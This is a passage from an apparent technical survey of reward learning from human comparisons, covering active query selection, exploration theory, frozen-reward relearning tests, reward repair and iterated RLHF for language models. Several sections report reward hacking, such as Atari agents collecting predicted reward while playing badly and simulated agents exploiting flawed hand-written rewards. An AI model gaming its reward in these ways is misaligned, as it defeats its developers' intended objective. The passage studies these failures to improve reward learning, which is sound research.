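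Meta's comparisons for *Llama 2* followed this pattern. Annotators rated how much better their chosen response was, and the share of answers marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Meta's researchers attribute this to better models, which made it hard to choose between two good responses. The annotators also wrote harder prompts over time, which may have contributed. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness comparisons where one response was significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible. The later batches were also much larger, growing from about 5,600 comparisons in the first to about 249,000 in the last, so the rounds with the most similar responses supplied much of the data.

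Close pairs are also harder to interpret. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds the rater's attention to the formula. If the difference in reward affects the answer half as strongly, the most information one answer can give about that difference falls to a quarter. If the rater's attention is also unknown, repeating the same comparison can't distinguish a small difference in reward from low attention. A long run of evenly split answers could mean that the rollouts are equally good or that the rater isn't looking closely.

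The learner can lose information about earlier failures. If it keeps only recent answers, as Christiano and colleagues did on Atari, the vase comparisons eventually drop out of the data. The vase entry returns to zero, and if the learner refits from scratch, so does the vase weight. The learned reward then favors the shortcut again. Keeping old answers prevents this in the two-feature example, because information from different rounds adds up. Keeping old answers also seems to have worked for Meta's chat models. As Nie and colleagues added three more batches, accuracy on finished conversations from the September batch stayed between 71% and 74%. They credit this partly to keeping the annotators' instructions much the same, so that old and new answers didn't conflict.

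The theoretical guarantees for repeated learning are also weakest for settled policies that have reliably learned to avoid something, which are the policies developers want. Kim and colleagues' main result assumes that under the target policy, every combination of features varies by at least some minimum amount λ, and the required batch size grows in proportion to 1/λ. If the ideal robot breaks a vase once in a million runs, λ can be no more than about one in a million, and the required batches become enormous. The convergence proof by Wu and colleagues makes a similar assumption for every policy that training might pass through.

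One remedy is to keep showing people rollouts that the current policy would no longer produce. In a variant by Kim and colleagues, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of responses, chosen before training to vary in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the assumption about λ is unnecessary. For the cleaning robot, the fixed half would still include rollouts with broken vases, however careful the robot became. However, the method has to work out a suitable mixture for every possible prompt, and Kim and colleagues don't settle whether it can avoid this.

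## Which comparisons are worth asking for, and how much do they save?

A policy produces far more rollouts than people can judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, most of which would hardly change the reward model if compared. The usual way to choose among them is to train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way, measuring disagreement by the variance of the models' predictions. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107, while predictions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.007.

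To test the rule of choosing pairs by disagreement, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs and simulated answers. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse policies than choosing at random. A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to random choice because they had found that choosing by disagreement brought no improvement and that maintaining several reward models slowed down the updates.

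### Why disagreement is a rough guide

An answer is useful if it leads to a better policy. Its *value of information* is how much more reward the learner can expect by acting on the answer than by not asking. Disagreement doesn't measure this, as the house example shows. The kitchen is worth 1 and the study 0. The garden is worth 0.5 or 2, and a newly discovered cellar is worth −1 or 0.9. Suppose the learner has four reward models, one for each combination of garden and cellar values, and considers them equally likely.

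| Question | Predicted chance that the person picks the first room | Value of a truthful answer, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Garden or kitchen? | 38% in two models, 73% in the other two | 0.25 |
| Cellar or study? | 27% in two models, 71% in the other two | 0 |

The models disagree more about the cellar, so the rule would pick that question. But the cellar is worth less than the kitchen in all four models, so the robot won't go there whatever the answer. The garden question could change where the robot goes. Even so, a single answer with Bradley-Terry noise is worth only about 0.02 per step, because the person might pick the worse room by mistake.

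*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two policies could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so choosing between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to reduce all its uncertainty asks about all four foods, but questions about these two are enough to find the best policy.

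Lindner and colleagues' method draws several reward functions from the learner's current beliefs and trains a policy on each. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference. States that both policies visit equally often don't affect this difference. In simulated driving and robot tasks, the method did as well as earlier ones or better, with significantly fewer questions. Its drawback is that training so many policies takes a lot of computation. The researchers reduced this by updating the policies only at intervals and continuing from the previous versions.

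Reward models can also agree because they are all wrong in the same way. After the cleaning robot's first round, for example, reward models that started with a vase weight of 0 would all predict that the owner prefers the shortcut, so the disagreement rule would skip the most important question.

Standard statistical criteria may not fit the problem either. D-optimality, for example, picks the questions that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the uncertainty about all the weights together. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such criteria ignore the structure of preference learning. On real preference datasets, their selection methods learned more from the same number of labels. Simple rules also failed on the related problem of ranking language models. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models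 Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), choosing prompts with uncertain outcomes consistently did worse than choosing at random, as did choosing prompts whose answers shared the least wording.

### Asking about behaviour before the policy reaches it

These rules mostly choose among rollouts a policy has already produced. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead generates hypothetical rollouts to ask about. Its method, ReQueST, could show the cleaning robot's owner a hypothetical collision with a vase before any robot breaks one.

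ReQueST first collects rollouts of random behaviour, without asking the person anything. From these it learns what starting states look like and what each action leads to. The second part is a *world model*, which lets the program imagine rollouts without acting. The program then searches for imagined rollouts of four kinds:

- rollouts on which several reward models disagree;
- rollouts with a high predicted reward, which may expose behaviour that the reward model overrates;
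- rollouts with a low predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behaviour to the data;
- rollouts unlike any that the person has already judged.

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program refits the reward models and searches again. Reddy and colleagues would have preferred to maximise the value of information directly, but that would require working out, for each possible question, how the updated reward would change the best policy and how well that policy would perform.

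The last two kinds of rollout can show people good behavior that the current policy never produces. In the earlier example, the trained robot never took the route to the lost ring because the reward model underrated it. A search for unfamiliar or low-scoring rollouts could find that route.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent started near its goal during training but on the far side of a trap during testing. A learner that used only questions about its own policy's rollouts never encountered the trap in training, and its agents failed 75% of the time in testing. ReQueST generated questions about hypothetical positions inside the trap. Its reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The researchers had designed this task so that ordinary rollouts would miss the trap. But ReQueST also did better in a car-racing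 game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, mainly because the other learners' questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road.

The method can only generate questions about things that its world model can represent. The world model needs recordings of a trap to learn what one looks like, so collecting the data may require entering unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that a developer can reuse the same world model for many tasks, and could build it from records of past failures instead. Imagined rollouts may also be unrealistic. Inventing positions that the agent couldn't reach helped in the navigation task, but in the racing game the method worked best when the rollouts obeyed the world model. Language models largely avoid this problem because a program can write a response without predicting how a physical environment would react.

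### A tenfold saving with a simulated human

Asghari and colleagues report a much larger saving for language models than the two- to fivefold gains they cite from earlier work. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of Google's open-weight language models, trained with 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements, simulates the human. It scores two responses and picks one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. To measure progress, they use the same reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. The *win rate* is the average probability that it prefers the trained policy's response.

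The team compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the human | Updates to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the comparisons |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Random | Every 25,600 comparisons, starting over |
| Online | Current policy | Random pair out of 16 responses | Every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most uncertain pair out of 16 responses | Every 64 comparisons |

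The last procedure needs many different reward estimates to find the most uncertain pair. Training a hundred 9-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much compute, so the team used one large network and attached an uncertainty head with 100 members. The large network turns each response into a list of numbers, and each member turns that list into a score. A member consists of two small networks whose outputs are added together. One keeps its random starting weights, and the other is trained on the human's answers. For responses similar to those in the data, the trained network learns to offset the random one, so the members' predictions become similar. For unfamiliar responses, the random parts still differ. This makes it less likely that all the members will make the same error, as the reward models in the vase example did. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of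 parameters.

For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses. The ensemble members predict the human's choice for every pair, and the program selects the pair whose predictions vary most for the human to compare. This may not be the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. If all 100 members predict a 50% chance that the human will prefer the first response, the answer is highly uncertain, but the variance is 0, so there is no reason to select that pair. If half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the answer will favour one half's predictions over the other's.

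In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from food is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which give the same answer in different words. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", because the human's choice shows which answer is right. Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it is simple and extreme. For a longer reading-comprehension prompt, the least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences, while the answers in the most informative pair give different reasons for the same conclusion.

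The team also had to stop online training from collapsing. Their training rule gives each response a signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half, and raises or lowers the response's probability accordingly. If one response has a 73% chance of winning, it gets +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. The team added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A constant of 0.02 would change these signals to +0.25 and −0.21. The nudge prevented the collapse and gave better results than slowing down the training or returning to an earlier version of the policy. The team doesn't explain why it works. Making a response less likely makes everything else more likely, including nonsense, and the nudge may offset this by favouring text that the policy actually writes.

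The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold.

The team also projects a 1,000-fold saving at one million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure's win rate w after n comparisons, where a and b are constants, and extended both curves. Matching the information-directed procedure at a million comparisons would then take a billion offline ones, which is 5,000 times as many as anyone collected in the experiment. The projection is very sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million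 would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that both win rates would approach 100% with enough data, which a 9-billion-parameter model may be unable to achieve.

### Separating new rollouts from better questions

The tenfold saving is the difference between the offline and information-directed procedures, so it combines the effects of several changes. Comparing offline with periodic learning isolates the effect of collecting new rollouts, because both use the same kind of reward model and the same training rule, and both choose pairs at random. The periodic procedure also restarts from the original policy each round, so any advantage in its final policy isn't simply due to longer training.

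The comparison between online and information-directed learning isolates the value of choosing questions, since online learning shows the human a random pair of responses and information-directed learning shows the most uncertain pair. Their reward models differ slightly, because the information-directed version computes its main score with a small network instead of a weighted sum, but the team found that this kind of network didn't improve the other procedures. The comparison between periodic and online learning is harder to interpret because they differ in how often they update, what training signal they use and how they select training pairs. For example, the online policy also trains on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which the human may never have compared.

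Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both online learning and the choice of questions. However, they tuned each procedure by trial and error, and they deliberately leave out details that others would need to reproduce the results. The same simulated human answers the questions and judges the final policies, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would prefer the result by the same margin.

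*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from choosing which comparisons to ask for. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy itself implies a reward for each response. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses whose implied rewards differed most. The rule was tested on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with several other models as judges. It barely changed win rates compared with random choice, and each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long.

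Selecting pairs did make training more stable in some cases. Training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on random pairs badly damaged its general abilities in some runs. On the harmlessness task, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed almost the same. The effect was much smaller for the other models.

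Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Asghari and colleagues, because the two teams tested different selection rules. Oh and colleagues chose pairs of responses whose implied rewards differed greatly. The model already predicts the answer for such a pair with confidence, so it learns something new mainly when that prediction is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead chose pairs on which the members of the uncertainty head disagreed. They also tried training without a reward model, which was much less effective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method and that larger models might behave differently.

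### Does the policy need to explore deliberately?

Designers could go beyond choosing among the available rollouts and have the policy produce unfamiliar behaviour for people to judge. Theorists disagree about when this is necessary. The alternative, *greedy* learning, trains the policy on the current best estimate of the reward, subject to the KL penalty, and people then judge the responses it produces. Theorists usually state results as *regret*, the total value lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy.

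Many exploration methods use *optimism*, which means adding a bonus to uncertain rewards so that the policy tries responses that might be good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that this can fail badly when the human only compares responses. Suppose the only possible responses are A, worth 1, and B and C, each worth 0. The learner measures its uncertainty about B and C relative to A. If it hasn't tried A yet, an optimistic estimate makes A's reward as low as possible so that B or C looks as good as possible by comparison. The learner therefore keeps comparing B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A.

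Let r_max be the highest possible reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. With probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least half a point in every round after the first, for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β is 10 and about 240 million when it is 20.

The paper's solution is to compare a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it, so the standard of comparison rises as the policies improve. If each new response were instead compared with one from the starting policy, and that policy nearly always gave a terrible response, almost anything would win, and the answers wouldn't show which of two winning responses was better. The method's regret grows as a power of T, with an exponent close to ½ when β is small, and it doesn't grow exponentially with r_max/β. The proof covers a fixed list of responses and no prompts, which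 is much simpler than training a language model.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that greedy learning can work without any bonus, with regret that grows only with log T. This is because the KL penalty prevents any response's probability from falling to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability can fall by at most a factor of exp(1/β) from its value under the starting policy. With β = 1, a response that starts at 1% keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, so people will still see it from time to time.

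The two results are compatible because the exponential delays were proved for particular optimistic methods, not for greedy learning. But the greedy guarantee also has an exponential factor, exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 when β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ when β = 0.02, which is about the value OpenAI used for its 2022 model InstructGPT, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful at that setting. In a simulation with six possible responses and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy learning had only slightly higher regret than optimistic learning.

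Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a stronger result by using a less demanding measure of loss. Ordinary regret measures whether the KL-penalised policy, which spreads probability over many responses, gets all of those probabilities right. Kang measures only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first. By this measure, the total loss of greedy learning stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. In simulations with six responses, the learner almost always ranked the best response first well before round 100.

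The main assumptions in Kang's proof are that the learner considers a compact set of possible rewards, that this set includes the true reward, and that the best response beats all others by a clear margin under every reward in the set. Even then, the limit on the total loss grows exponentially as the range of rewards widens or the KL penalty weakens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, reducing β from 1 to ⅓ raises the limit by a factor of at least 9 million. The limit is probably much too pessimistic, since the simulations settled down at about the same speed for both values of β.

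Under the same conditions, Kang proves that the learner doesn't need new rollouts. Even if it asks only about the starting policy's responses, its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. But the speed depends on how often the starting policy produces responses on which the candidate rewards differ. If two candidates differ only on a response that appears one time in a thousand, few of the comparisons can distinguish them, and the theorem requires roughly a million times as many comparisons.

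The case for deliberate exploration is therefore strongest when the best behaviour is very rare under the starting policy. If the cleaning robot initially takes the route to the lost ring once in a million runs, the KL penalty may keep that route possible, but the robot's owner will probably never see it. The information-directed procedure of Asghari and colleagues wouldn't solve this problem, because it uses uncertainty only to choose among 16 responses that the policy has already written, and it trains the policy greedily on the main reward estimate. To find a response that the policy almost never writes, a program would have to search for it deliberately, as ReQueST does with imagined rollouts.

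## In games and simulated control, does asking throughout training give a better reward?

Researchers often test reward learning on games and simulated robots because they know the true reward there. They can hide it from the learner, use it to answer the comparisons, and then measure the policy's performance against it. This lets them check separately whether asking throughout training gives a better policy and whether it gives a better reward, meaning one that would also train a new policy to behave well. Someone who needs only the policy can discard the reward after training, but the reward has to work for other policies if they later want to train a different network or use a stronger learning algorithm.

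The experiments support the claim about policies much more strongly than the claim about rewards.

### Asking everything at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time. One variant collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. It used about as many as the full method, 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game, so only the timing of the questions differed. The answers came from the true reward, and the researchers averaged five runs for each robotics task and three for each game.

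This variant performed poorly, and some of its policies behaved strangely. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a player gains a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. One-shot training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score, which led to very long volleys. Such a policy ties with its opponent, whereas the full method won by about 20 points. The policy probably learned this behavior because the clips came from an untrained player, which misses most balls and hardly ever scores. Those clips differ mainly in whether the player missed, so people's answers show that missing is bad but contain little about scoring, much as the cleaning robot's first clips contained nothing about vases.

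Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during policy training and not only before it. But the test put one-shot learning at a disadvantage, because the early clips showed more or less random movement. Clips of an expert, or of a half-trained policy from an earlier project, would have shown points being won as well as lost. The result is good evidence that asking only about an untrained policy is not enough, but weaker evidence that the later questions have to be about the particular policy in training.

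It also does not settle the second claim. The one-shot variant trained a new policy on a finished reward, while the full method developed the policy and the reward together. The researchers did not report training a new policy on the full method's finished reward.

### Freezing the reward from a successful run

Ibarz and colleagues ran that test a year later on nine Atari games. Their policies began by imitating an expert's recorded play and then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. The program collected 500 simulated answers before this training and 6,300 during it. Every 100,000 steps, it trained the reward model further on all the answers so far. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

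The new agents did not do significantly better than the policies trained in the loop in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The new agents should have had an easier task, because they trained from the first step on a reward fitted to 6,800 answers, while the original policies started with a reward fitted to 500. Choosing the best run also favoured the frozen reward.

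Results from Private Eye show that a policy's high score can be a misleading guide to the quality of its learned reward. With some extra comparisons that favoured the expert's clips, the policy trained in the loop scored about 52,000, compared with 42,500 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. But a new agent trained on a frozen learned reward for the same game learned to collect predicted reward while playing badly.

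The reward model's accuracy on its own data was also a poor guide to how well the agent would play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, its loss on the comparisons was close to the lowest value possible, but the frozen rewards failed. In Enduro, the agent played well even though the loss was more than four times the minimum. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the simulated human picked a winner even between nearly identical clips. The reward model never learned these tiny differences, but it learned the important ones, such as crashes.

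Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits to the timing of the learned rewards, which matched the true rewards reasonably well when summed over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. For example, if opening a door is worth 100 points, a reward model might spread these points evenly over the ten steps before the door opens. In ordinary play, nearly every approach ends with an open door, so the totals agree. But an agent that approaches the door every 25 steps and turns back at the last step collects 90 predicted points each time, or 3,600 in 1,000 steps, without ever opening the door. Comparisons of ordinary play would rarely expose the error, because the approach and the opening usually fall within the same clip.

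### Two readings of the frozen-reward result

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that live feedback fixes such loopholes. Once an exploit makes up a noticeable share of the policy's behaviour, it appears in the clips the human compares, and the updated reward model can score it lower. Their ordinary training runs give this some support. The score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

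A research agenda from the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), cites both sets of experiments in favour of collecting feedback while the agent trains, and adds that the agent should ideally help to decide when to ask, because supplying feedback in time could otherwise be too expensive. The Atari experiments show why timing matters. Their labelling schedule implies roughly 50 new comparisons per update of the reward model at the start of training and about 5 at the end. At the end, an exploit that filled a tenth of the policy's time would appear in only about one new clip per update. When real people gave the answers, they did so about every six hours, and the program updated the reward model about twelve times in between.

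The frozen rewards still contained loopholes, even though they were learned from 6,800 answers collected at every stage of a successful run. Lost data can't explain this, because the program had kept all the old answers. More probably, the original policy had settled into good play and no longer tried the behaviour that the reward model overrated. A new agent makes its mistakes in a different order, and when the reward is frozen, nobody corrects the mistakes that earn a high reward.

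Both readings can be true, because regular questions can keep one policy learning the intended behavior without producing a reward that is safe for another policy to train on. But the experiment changed two things at once, since the new agent was untrained and received no feedback. Training the original policy further on the frozen reward would have shown whether it would eventually find the loopholes as well. Giving the new agent fresh comparisons would have shown how many more answers it would take to fix the reward. The experiment also had no one-shot reward for comparison, so the failures don't show that repeated asking made the reward worse.

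### When more training makes the reward worse

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this kind of test. In *relearning*, researchers freeze a learned reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and measure that policy by the true reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards fail this test has learned a policy and shouldn't count as learning a reward.

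Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied the policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds of questions. They did ten runs at each setting and trained five new policies on each resulting reward, giving 50 relearned policies per setting.

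Longer training improved the original policies but made the relearned policies worse. A developer who chose the training length by how well the original policy performed would therefore have picked the reward that was least useful for training another policy.

To look for a cause, McKinney and colleagues compared the clips from a 1-million-step run with those from an 8-million-step run. The shorter run's clips came from across the range of true reward, while most of the longer run's clips showed high reward. This follows from how the questions were spaced. If the robot needed 800,000 steps to learn to run well, for example, 1,600 of the shorter run's 2,000 questions would come while it was still learning, compared with only 200 in the longer run.

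A new policy begins by flailing, and it improves only if the reward correctly scores some kinds of flailing above others. A reward model fitted mostly to good running has little data for this. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Adding comparisons of clumsy movement to the long run's data would test it directly. If they are right, the problem is the reverse of the one in Pong, where the one-shot data covered beginner play but not skilled play.

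Both the short and the long runs included questions throughout training, so the experiment doesn't compare repeated with one-shot learning. It shows that the same number of answers can produce a better or worse reward depending on how much the policy changes between rounds.

The effect did not appear in a much simpler setting, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner of the bottom row. With longer training, the relearned policies improved and then levelled off, and they did slightly better than the originals. But after about 400,000 steps the learned reward drifted away from the true one, as measured by a distance that ignores harmless differences such as scale. Evidently, a reward can get worse by that measure without harming the policies trained on it.

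McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world, the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the learned reward in every round, as a new policy would, or explores too little and fails completely. In the grid, the program also calculated the relearned policy directly from the reward instead of training it by trial and error. This difference fits their hypothesis about beginners, because there was no unskilled early stage for the reward to guide.

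### Averaging several reward models

A second grid showed a different weakness. It has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so there were few clips of the outside room. As a result, the reward model's scores for the outside were largely arbitrary, and some were higher than any inside. When McKinney and colleagues relearned policies from a single reward model, some did much better than the originals, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

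Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, removed the failures. Every relearned policy then did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model as with five, so someone watching only those policies would have missed the benefit.

The averaging works because arbitrary errors partly cancel. The outside room has about 200 cells. If the errors in their scores were independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the most overrated cell would score about 2.7 too high. Averaging five independent models would reduce this to about 1.2. If the inside room's advantage were 2, a new policy trained on a single model would tend to go outside, and one trained on the average would not. Averaging would not remove errors that all five models share.

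The researchers report this benefit only for the grid, and they warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones. They also leave open whether the Atari failures have the same cause as those in HalfCheetah.

### Repairing a reward that a person wrote

The learners so far had to build the whole reward from people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start instead with a reward that someone has written by hand and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats three steps:

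1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It pairs that policy's rollouts with rollouts from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and asks which rollout in each pair is better.
3. It fits a correction g to all the answers so far and adds it to the hand-written reward.

Many corrections would fit the answers, so the method prefers small ones of a particular kind. It minimises

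L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(W)²].

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The first mean covers pairs of rollouts, A and B, that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly, and it discourages changes to their scores. The second covers pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly, where W is the rollout the person preferred. Penalising changes to W's score pushes the method to lower the score of the worse rollout instead of raising W's. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

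In the cleaning robot example, it matters whether the method raises the safe route's score or lowers the shortcut's. Suppose the robot's owner writes a reward that counts only dirt, so the shortcut again scores 3 and the safe route 2. The reference policy takes the safe route, which the owner prefers. Raising the safe route's score to 4 would fix the ranking, but the robot would then only repeat that route. If the method lowers the shortcut's score to 1 instead, the robot can move on to a third route that collects 2.5 units of dirt and breaks nothing.

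Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks whose hand-written rewards were known to go wrong:

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Behaviour it produces | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose monitoring | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Poor care for a patient with diabetes | 1,521 |
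| Traffic control | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block a ramp so that others can't join the motorway | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The data are less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. In the traffic task, for example, the 361 comparisons in a round come from pairing each of 19 new rollouts with each of 19 reference rollouts. The answers were generated from the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

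After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than the alternatives in every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. The researchers later repeated the main comparisons with nine runs per method. In every task except traffic, repair was significantly better than each alternative at some point. No alternative was significantly better than repair at any point after the questions began.

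### Why repeated questions alone did not fix the reward

The alternatives also asked new questions in every round, but this did not prevent failures. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had been trained on many pairs in which the better rollout visited more tomatoes. It learned to reward standing on a tomato square, so its policy stayed on one square forever. Its performance then rose and fell as more answers arrived.

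Another method also corrected the hand-written reward, but it asked for comparisons between the current policy's rollouts and used only the ordinary loss. Its policy always went to the sprinkler, so no comparison could show that going there was the mistake. The better rollouts were the ones that happened to water more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward for that path, and the next policy took it again.

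Comparing the current policy with the reference policy supplied the missing contrast. When the researchers replaced half of these comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone, early results got worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, and later results got worse in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, though, the mixture eventually did better. The reference policy didn't need to be good, since an untrained one worked about as well. The hand-written reward mattered more, because when the method started from a random reward in the tomato task, it never got close to the best possible performance.

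Once the new policy reliably beats the reference policy, people's answers agree with the current reward and give little reason to change it, even if a better policy exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example where this happens. They also prove that when the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming people compare every possible pair of rollouts from the two policies and make no errors. This guarantee is very weak if the reference policy is untrained.

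### Does the repaired reward train a new policy?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran a relearning test. They froze the repaired rewards for the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks and trained new policies on them with different random seeds. All three rewards again produced nearly optimal policies. When the researchers kept training for longer than in any round of the repair, the traffic policy held steady and the pandemic policy improved, but the glucose policy eventually got worse. They advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies trained during the repair.

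The rewards from these three tasks worked better for relearning than those from Atari and HalfCheetah, perhaps partly because each round's policy started again from the reference policy instead of continuing from the previous round. Each round therefore resembles a relearning test whose results go back to the human. If a restarted policy finds an exploit within the usual training time, it will appear in the next comparisons. An exploit that takes longer to find stays hidden, which would fit the decline in the glucose task. But the researchers did not compare restarting with continuing, and the hand-written reward may account for much of the difference.

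## Does repeating the rounds help language models?

A language model can already write passable answers before any reward training. Comparisons of those answers give more information about good behaviour than comparisons of clips of a flailing robot, so language models are a fairer test of one-shot learning than Pong was. Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeating the rounds still helps. They used a gold reward in place of people, so they could check the learned reward against it in every round.

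### Four rounds with a simulated human

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team first trained it to imitate example responses from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing RLHF methods. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold reward had 7 billion. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward picked the better one.
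2. The team fitted a new reward model, starting from the same initial network every time.
3. They trained a policy on the learned reward for 6,000 steps of PPO and regularly scored its responses to 2,000 other instructions with the gold reward.

The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration. Each seed took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours of gold scoring, which may be why the models are small.

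The KL penalty was very weak, so it did little to prevent overoptimisation. With β at 0.0001, a policy that moved 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward on average.

Overoptimisation did appear in the first round, when the gold score collapsed to below zero beyond about 200 nats. The zero point is a convention, so the size of the fall matters more than the sign. When the policy restarted from the original model in every round, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the learned score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the team tried.

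Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which policy training makes more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The distributions became more alike as the policy's responses approached those in the reward model's data, then diverged as the policy moved beyond them. This divergence happened in every round and was fastest in the first, so new comparisons slowed it but didn't stop it.

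Ideally, repeating the rounds would lead to a *performatively stable* reward. If the developers train a policy on it, collect comparisons of that policy's responses and refit the reward, they get the same reward back. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward changes the policy's responses only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that training with PPO generally breaks this condition. The cleaning robot example shows why. If the safe route scores 2 and a refit raises the shortcut's score from 1.9 to 2.1, the reward has hardly changed, but the best policy switches routes completely.

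### Fresh comparisons or more comparisons?

By the fourth round, the team had collected 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. More data reduces overoptimisation even without new policies, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with asking about new behaviour. Wolf and colleagues varied how they used the data, along with two other parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options tested |
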